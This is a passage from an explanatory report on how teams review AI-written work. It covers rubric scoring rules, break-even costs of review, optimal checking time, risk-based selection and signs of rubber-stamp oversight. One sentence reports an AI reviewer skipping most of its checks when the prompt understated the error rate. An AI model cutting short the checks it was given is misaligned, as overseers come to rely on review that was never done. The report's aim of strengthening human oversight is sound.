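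The rubrics were still informative. Only 5.9% of all attempts reached the right conclusion, so choosing the highest-scoring tenth raised the success rate almost sixfold. The low correlation also exaggerates the problem, because a correlation tends to be low when nearly all the outcomes are the same. A successful attempt had a higher rubric score than an unsuccessful one 79% of the time. The program may also have rejected some valid but unexpected conclusions.

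Diks and colleagues meant the rubrics to measure partial progress, and they advise against using them in place of the final check. In some high-scoring failures, the agent did most of the analysis correctly and then chose the wrong answer at the end. Such work scores high on a rubric that awards points for each step, but its conclusion is useless to someone who needs the right answer.

### Mandatory criteria

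The simplest repair for the billing rubric is a rule that no reply can pass with the wrong amount. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, uses a strict version of this rule. Work that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. Otherwise the score is:

score = 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i

Here g is the share of "good-to-have" criteria that the work meets, and i is the share of "ideal" ones. Extra polish can raise the score of acceptable work, but it cannot make a financial model with the wrong discount rate acceptable.

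*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, gives zero to work that breaks a "gate", for example by altering the project's own tests, and caps the score of work that fails a "blocker" at a limit such as 60%. The next table applies similar rules to the two billing replies, with the amount and the due date as mandatory criteria. The last row gives points only for groups of criteria that the reply meets in full: the three payment facts, the answer and its language, and the greeting and template.

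| Scoring rule | Reply A (wrong amount) | Reply B (no greeting or template) |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all points | 85 | 80 |
| Limit the score to 60 after a mandatory failure | 60 | 80 |
| Score zero after a mandatory failure | 0 | 80 |
| Give points only for complete groups | 55 | 80 |

With a pass mark of 75, all three alternatives reject the reply with the wrong amount and pass the other. The case for mandatory criteria rests mainly on this kind of reasoning. Neither benchmark tests whether such criteria lower the escape rate of real work.

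Mandatory criteria can also cause false rejections. If a grader wrongly fails each of ten mandatory criteria 2% of the time, and these mistakes are unrelated, it will reject 18% of sound items. The list should therefore be short, and a person should confirm any failure that depends on judgement.

Partial scores remain useful for tracking progress. Four of the models tested on *ExpertCrowd-SWE* earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of attempts, which made them hard to tell apart. With partial credit, their scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, and one was clearly ahead. A team can use the mandatory criteria to decide whether an item passes and record the partial score separately.

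A program should apply the rule after the grader has judged each criterion. In the *RubricBench* tests, AI judges sometimes noted that a response failed an essential requirement in a human-written rubric, then preferred it anyway because its explanation was better.

### Grouped criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether combining criteria differently would undo the damage from training on summed points. The table shows the medical results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs.

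| Training score | Score on physicians' separate criteria | Score on detailed case rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Points added up, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Points added up, with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from a judge who reads the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
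| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria, while new weights and shorter answers had little effect. This is good evidence that adding up points caused part of the problem. But even the best version remained far below the untrained model on those criteria, and the model could still gain points by adding material that satisfied another group.

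A failure clause names something, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels a group's points whatever else the answer contains. Removing these clauses lowered the score from 36.8 to 34.5, but a difference that small could come from ordinary variation between training runs. In science, grouping the original criteria helped much less than rewriting them as groups.

These results show which scoring rules trained a better model, but not how many more defects a human reviewer would catch with grouped criteria. A team could measure that by planting errors and scoring the same reviews under both rules.

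### A separate overall judgement

A reviewer may notice a defect that no criterion covers. Nagl describes JudgmentBench, a study in which practising attorneys judged legal work that researchers had produced at three levels of quality. When the attorneys chose the better of two pieces, their choices correlated at 0.91 with the intended order. Their rubric scores correlated at only 0.15.

The study probably favoured overall comparisons. The researchers created the quality levels by instructing a language model, so the better pieces tended to be better in every way. Nobody had checked the rubrics against graded work either. A comparison also shows only which piece is better, so one piece would still win if both were defective.

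An overall judgement works best as an addition to the rubric. Before filling in the rubric, the reviewer could answer one question, such as "Would you use this as it is?", and give a reason for any "no". When an item passes the rubric but gets a "no", someone should find out why. The reason may be a personal preference, a criterion the reviewer wrongly marked as met, or a fault the rubric doesn't cover.

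If the overall judgement earns points, the team should limit them. Nagl suggests capping them at a tenth of the total and always requiring a written reason. A larger, unexplained share would bring back the inconsistency the rubric was meant to reduce.

### Testing the rubric on varied attempts

A team can test a rubric before relying on it, using a method that Hasanbeig and colleagues developed for AI-written spreadsheets:

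1. Collect attempts at the same task from authors or AI models that work in different ways.
2. Grade every attempt against every criterion and record the evidence for each verdict.
3. Look for important differences between attempts that no criterion covers, and for criteria that good attempts fail.
4. Revise the rubric, then grade the same attempts again.

The attempts should vary in quality as well as style, because a set of uniformly good ones won't reveal what the rubric misses.

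Their rubrics passed 29.5% of 312 wrong spreadsheets and failed none of the 190 that the benchmark's own checker accepted. Rubrics that the same model wrote from only the task and the original file passed 42.6% of the wrong spreadsheets, even though they were almost five times as long and covered more of the corrections that the benchmark required.

The first drafts of the better rubrics did about as well as the revised ones, so testing the rubrics on attempts doesn't explain that improvement. The drafts were probably better because the model that wrote them had seen how the original spreadsheet differed from the correct answer.

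The evidence for the revisions is weaker. The researchers used attempts from three AI models to revise some of the rubrics. AI agents audited 19 of the revisions and judged that 11 improved the rubric, four made it worse and four made little difference. In one kind of failure, a revised rubric accepted a mistake that all three models had made. The audit also found that the benchmark's reference answer was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks, so when good attempts disagree with the rubric, that is a reason to check both the attempts and the rubric.

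Asking a language model to find a rubric's faults is not enough. When Aich and colleagues gave a model a mix of original rubrics and copies with planted faults, it correctly labelled only 18% of the originals as sound.

### Adding criteria from escaped defects

Audits and complaints reveal defects in work that passed the rubric. For each one, the team should check whether a criterion already covers it. If one does, the reviewer made a mistake or the scoring rule allowed the work to pass despite the defect, and a new criterion won't help. If none does, the team can write one for that kind of defect. *KWBench* similarly links each mandatory criterion to a specific failure and its consequences. Experts may disagree about the ideal answer and still agree that a particular mistake would cause harm.

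Auditing a random sample of passed items makes it easy to find common faults that the rubric omits. If 9% of passed items have the same unlisted fault, a sample of 30 has a 94% chance of including at least one of them. If that 9% is split evenly among eight different faults, the chance of finding any particular fault is only 29%. Finding rare faults will take larger audits or reports from users.

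Before adopting a new criterion, the team should test it on the defective item that prompted it, other examples of the same fault, and some sound items. The other examples show whether the wording is too narrow, and the sound items show whether the criterion causes false rejections.

Each change should produce a new version of the rubric. Nagl recommends that examiners who correct a rubric during grading regrade every earlier answer on the changed criteria, so that everyone faces the same standard. A team that can't regrade its old work should at least record which version each item passed, because a better rubric can lower the pass rate even when the work has not changed. If new criteria covered half the faults that the rubric omitted in the opening example, a perfect reviewer would pass 84 outputs instead of 88, and the escape rate would fall from 9.1% to 4.8%.

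## Deciding whether to keep, change or remove the review

A review can remove defects and still cost more than those defects would have. Reviewers spend time reading, authors spend time revising rejected work (some of which was already sound), and the people who need the work have to wait. A team can compare these costs with the benefit by working out how expensive a defect would have to be for the review to pay for itself:

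break-even cost per defect = total cost of the review ÷ net number of defects it removes

Lijo uses this kind of ratio to compare work done with and without AI. The idea is borrowed from health economists, who divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it brings.

Suppose 1,000 items arrive in a month and 50 are defective. The reviewer rejects 30 of the defective items and 45 of the sound ones. The authors repair 28 of the 30 but break 3 of the 45, so the review removes 25 defects overall.

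| Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Reading 1,000 items at 5 minutes each | 5,000 |
| Revising 30 defective items at 20 minutes each | 600 |
| Revising 45 sound items at 20 minutes each | 900 |
| Delay, if the team would give up 1 minute of staff time per item to avoid it | 1,000 |
| Total | 7,500 |

The break-even point is 7,500 minutes ÷ 25 defects, or five hours per defect. The review saves time overall if an escaped defect takes longer than that to deal with, on average. The break-even point is only as precise as the count of defects removed. If the review could plausibly have removed anywhere from 10 to 40 defects, the break-even point is between about three and 12.5 hours.

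An average can also obscure the effect of rare, severe defects. If 24 of the 25 defects would take 30 minutes each to fix later and one would take 100 hours, the total is 6,720 minutes, and the review takes slightly more time than it saves. With two 100-hour defects, the review clearly saves time. One month of auditing can't show whether the usual number is one or two, so the team should use several years of incidents to estimate the time lost to severe defects.

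Lijo's AI reviewer skipped most of its checks when the prompt understated the error rate. At three minutes per lookup, skipping them would have been worthwhile only if a wrong figure led to a loss of less than about 95 minutes, but the prompt put that loss at 600 minutes.

### How long to spend checking

Lijo also models how much time a reviewer should spend on each item, using a theory of search that B. O. Koopman wrote up for the US Navy in 1946. If a draft contains a defect, the chance of finding it within t minutes is:

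chance of finding it = 1 − e^(−t/κ)

Here κ is the average time the reviewer takes to find a defect when there is one. If κ is 5 minutes, the reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the defect in the first 5 minutes and an 86% chance within 10, so each extra minute adds less to that chance than the one before.

Finding a defect saves the difference between what it would cost later and what it costs to repair now. When defects are rare enough, even the first minute of checking costs more than it is likely to save. That happens below this defect rate:

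threshold = κ ÷ (cost of an escaped defect − cost of repairing it now)

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped defect counts as 600 minutes, so the threshold defect rate is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%. Above that threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(defect rate ÷ threshold).

| Defect rate before checking | Best checking time | Defective share afterwards |
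|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |

In this model, a better author saves checking time, but the final work doesn't have fewer defects until the author's defect rate falls below the threshold. Making the work easier to check does reduce the defects in the final work. If reviewers could find defects in half the time, the threshold would fall to 0.42%.

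Underrating an author is safer than overrating one. With the same example values and a true defect rate above 8.5%, a reviewer who underestimates the author's error rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes of checking per item but loses 33.5 minutes overall because of the extra defects. A reviewer who overestimates it tenfold loses only 7 minutes.

Before a team stops checking, it needs evidence that the defect rate is below the threshold. By the rule of three, this takes about 3 ÷ threshold audits that find no defects, or about 352 for a threshold of 0.85%. The auditors have to examine unreviewed drafts, because reviewed work shows only the defects that remain after the review.

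Fewer clean audits are needed to justify skipping a check when the check takes a long time relative to the harm an error would cause. In Lijo's experiment, checking a whole brief took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong, and about 67 clean audits would have been enough to justify skipping it. The AI author produced 140 briefs without a natural error, which puts its error rate below about 2.1%. That limit is somewhat optimistic because it treats the briefs as independent, when they came from only 20 sets of company accounts.

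The model rests on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| A draft has at most one defect that matters | The formulas don't apply to drafts with several |
| The chance of finding a defect follows the curve above | The threshold and the best checking times change, and the defective share afterwards is no longer constant |
| Repairs always work | Some defects remain even after the reviewer finds them |
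| The reviewer knows the true defect rate and minimises the total cost | Reviewers who overrate the author let more defects through |
| The reviewer uses all the planned time, even after finding a defect | The defective share afterwards varies, from 0.84% when 2% of drafts are defective to 0.60% when 30% are |
| The reviewer raises no false alarms | Checking costs more than the model predicts |

For any curve, reviewers who overrate an author check no more than they should and let through at least as many defects as they would with an accurate view. The rule for the number of clean audits also holds for any curve, once the team has set a threshold.

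The AI reviewer's behaviour only partly fitted the model. It caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine, so extra checking brought diminishing returns. But when it could choose, it looked up either nothing or everything in 96% of reviews, whereas the model predicts a gradual increase. Lijo has not tested the model on people. A team should therefore use the model to see which quantities matter, and put in its own values instead of adopting 0.85% as a standard.

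### Reviewing by risk

In the example with 1,000 items, suppose a risk score can pick out 100 items that contain 30 of the 50 defects. If the reviewer's error rates are the same for these 100 items and the other 900, the break-even costs for the two groups are very different.

| Group | Defects before review | Cost of review | Net defects removed | Break-even cost per defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
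| Riskiest 100 items | 30 | 1,020 minutes | 16.6 | About 1 hour |
| Other 900 items | 20 | 6,480 minutes | 8.4 | About 13 hours |
| All items | 50 | 7,500 minutes | 25 | 5 hours |

If a defect costs eight hours, reviewing everything pays on average, but the team would do better to review only the riskiest tenth.

Risk scores this good are realistic for code. Adams and colleagues give an example in which Meta's score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that go on to cause production incidents. Kurup (2026) reports in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* that a model tested on Amazon Prime Video's code and a public dataset found 83% of risky changes on average. Code complexity was a much better predictor than the number of lines changed, which was unreliable. Both systems still miss a sizeable share of harmful changes.

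For other AI-written work, a team might use the AI's stated confidence to decide which cases people should review. Chatrath and colleagues tested this on audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To be confident of at least 76% accuracy overall, people would have had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet's, because Sonnet's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five levels of confidence, and the procedure sent all its cases to a person. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people get 90% of the cases they review right, but did not measure this.

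A confidence cut-off can also stop working after a small change to the prompt. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used GPT-4o with eight setups to sort 1,200 UK parliamentary questions by topic. All eight were between 68.2% and 70.3% accurate, but a rule that sent outputs scoring below 0.99 to a person would have flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of them, depending on the setup. In the setup that flagged fewest, the software may have read the score before the model's answer was determined. Even if that was the cause, a team using this setup would still need to notice that almost no outputs were going to review.

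Teams should compare methods of choosing items for review by how many errors each finds within the number of items they can review. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compared an AI judge's scores with a probe of a model's internal signals, in six combinations of model and mathematics test. In one combination, the probe was no better than the judge at ranking all the answers, but when each method could flag only 5% of answers, the probe found more errors in all six.

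### Reviewing disagreements, second readers and random checks

Reviewing only the answers that graders disagree on misses the errors they share. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), two language models judged 874 answers about Indian financial regulations and agreed on 698. A person checked 174 of the disagreements and sided with the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 56.9%, so Gemini was wrong on about 75. The person also checked 64 of the verdicts that the models agreed on and rejected 7. At that rate, the 698 shared verdicts would contain roughly 76 more errors, so reviewing only the disagreements would have found around half of Gemini's mistakes.

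Yorke's results are similar. For each of 191 questions, all eight setups gave the same label, which differed from the human label. These questions account for about half of the default setup's apparent errors, although some of the human labels may be wrong.

A second independent reader can catch some of the defects the first one missed, but using one everywhere takes a lot of time. In the example, the first reader misses 12 defects among the riskiest 100 items and 8 among the others. If a second reader finds a third of these, the reading time alone is about two hours per extra defect in the risky group and 28 hours in the rest.

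Whichever items a team selects, it should also review a random share of the others to learn what the selection rule misses. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) shows that when people check a random sample, the estimates stay valid even if the AI judges are biased or make the same mistakes, although poor judges make the estimates less precise. Random checks matter most where people see very little of the work. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50.

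### Which judgements to send to people

A reviewer doesn't have to judge every aspect of an item. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and used assessments of these to predict each paper's average reviewer score on a 10-point scale. With AI assessments alone, the typical error was about 0.70 points. With one AI model, adding human judgements on three aspects (evidence for the claims, originality and significance) reduced the error to 0.475, while using human judgements on all ten gave 0.481.

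The alternative of asking people about the aspects on which they will probably disagree with the AI did clearly worse. If an AI always scores clarity one point too high, a program can subtract the point without a person's help. Human judgement adds most where the AI's scores don't reflect real differences between papers and those differences affect the outcome.

Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgements from existing reviews. Their target was the reviewers' scores, which may be poor measures of quality. They make no claim about time saved, because a reviewer has to read the paper however many questions they answer.

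Tan and colleagues' method never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned it. A rule that learns from past decisions will tend to miss any rare but serious problem. They therefore recommend having people always judge some aspects, such as safety and legal compliance, and giving a random share of items a full review. Keeping ethics in the human part of the review added one question and barely affected accuracy.

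### Signs that a review has become a formality

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, distinguishes substantive review from ceremonial sign-off, and warns that overloaded reviewers and fluent AI output turn the first into the second. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) similarly argues that review becomes nominal when the volume of work stays above what reviewers can handle. Comparing the time needed with the time available can reveal overload. Reading 1,000 items for 5 minutes each takes 83 hours, but reviewers with a total of 40 hours can spend an average of at most 2.4 minutes on each.

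Three routine figures are worth watching, though each can have a harmless explanation.

| Figure | Why it is a warning | Why it may be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Very short reviews | Nobody could have read the item in that time | The item was trivial, or the reviewer had already read it elsewhere |
| Approvals without comment | The reviewer may not have looked for faults | Sound work needs no comment |
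| Reviewers who never reject anything | They may approve by habit | The work may have few defects |

The last figure is especially easy to misread. If 1% of items are defective, a reviewer who catches 60% of defects and never rejects sound work has a 55% chance of rejecting nothing in 100 items. If 10% are defective, that chance falls to about 0.2%.

Comments are also hard to interpret. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* merges routine remarks such as "LGTM" ("looks good to me") with other review comments because its annotators disagreed so often when they tried to separate them. At the company where reviews with comments fell by almost half, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

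More rejections are not necessarily better either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends recording how often people reject or correct AI output and how long they take, but warns that a high correction rate does not show that oversight is good. If managers set targets for these figures, reviewers can meet them by leaving a page open or adding an empty comment.

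The team should follow up a warning with a test. It can audit a random sample of the fastest quarter of approvals and a sample of slower ones for the same kind of work. If the fast approvals have no more escaped defects than the slower ones, speed isn't the problem. The team can then plant errors to check whether a reviewer who never rejects anything would notice a defect.

### Reasons to keep a review that catches few defects

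Some reviews have purposes that a catch rate doesn't measure. A team can also test whether a review achieves these purposes, and can sometimes find an easier way to achieve them.

One purpose of a review is accountability. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, respondents wanted a clearly identified person to be responsible for AI-written changes. But a signature can also leave someone blamed for a decision they had no real power to change. To test accountability, a manager could choose a few past approvals at random and ask the approvers what evidence they relied on and whether they had the time and authority to refuse. *Plausible Is Not Enough* also suggests experiments on how statements of ownership affect approval decisions.

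The law may require a person to be involved. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and Yorke notes that Article 26(2) requires organisations using them to ensure overseers have competence, training, authority and support. Meta does not allow automatic approval of code covered by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting.

A reviewer who simply accepts the automated output may not satisfy a legal duty to provide human review. The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of a manager who rejects a job applicant with a click because of a low automated score, and does not regard this as meaningful human involvement. The law firm Stevens & Bolton summarises the regulator's draft guidance as requiring a decision-maker who understands the basis of the output and can override it. A lawyer has to say whether the duty applies.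 If it does, the team can test whether its reviewers meet the standard by giving them cases in which the automated recommendation is wrong. The EU institutions' data protection supervisor advises matching oversight to the risk, so lighter checks may be enough for low-risk uses (EDPS, 2026).

Reviewers also learn about work they didn't do. Adams and colleagues think that automatic approval currently reduces shared knowledge at Meta only a little, because the changes it covers differ from those people usually review, but this could change as it expands. A team could choose reviewers at random, then ask people who had and hadn't reviewed a piece of work to explain it or fix a fault in it. If reviewers do no better, the review isn't spreading knowledge. If they do better, a short monthly walkthrough might spread knowledge just as well in less time.

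Another purpose of the review is to deter careless work. The trial in which authors know in advance which batches the team will review can measure this effect. It could also include a batch in which the team reviews one item in five, chosen at random. If the drafts in that batch are as good as those in a fully reviewed batch, random checks deter careless work as well as full review does, and the team reads only a fifth as many items.

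### A monthly routine

The following routine would suit a team that handles about 1,000 items a month:

1. For every item, record the kind of work, the author or AI model, the reviewer, the decision and the time spent. Keep the submitted and final versions.
2. Choose 50 passed items and 20 rejected or repaired ones at random. Have someone audit them without knowing the decisions, including both versions of the 20.
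3. Calculate the escape rate, catch rate and false rejection rate from the last six months of audits, leaving out months before a change of AI model or rubric.
4. Calculate the net number of defects removed and the break-even cost, separately for high-risk and low-risk work if there is enough data.
5. Read every escaped defect and decide whether the reviewer, the rubric or the selection rule missed it.
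6. Make at most one change to the review, and write down what result would reverse it.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests also recording whether AI helped with the review, how severe each defect was and how long it took to find.

At 15 minutes per version, the audit takes about 23 hours a month, compared with 125 hours for the review in the example. The six-month total matters because 50 audits are too few to show that the escape rate is low.

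| Finding | Change to make |
|---|---|
| Enough clean audits show that submitted drafts of one kind are below the threshold | Stop reviewing all of them and check a random share |
| For low-risk work, the break-even cost is higher than the cost of a defect | Limit full review to riskier work |
| Defects are costly and the catch rate is low | Give reviewers more time or better evidence, or add an independent second reader for risky items |
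| Revisions break almost as many items as they repair | Have someone confirm each objection before the author acts on it |
| The results are too uncertain to decide | Keep the current review and continue the audits |

A team that relaxes a review also needs a rule for restoring it. Meta keeps a separate record for each set of instructions that an AI agent uses to change code. Changes made with those instructions can skip human review only if the record for the previous 60 days shows no production incidents, few reversals, few rejections by people and enough completed changes to judge. A team could apply the same conditions to each kind of work it stops reviewing, and start a new record whenever it changes the AI model.
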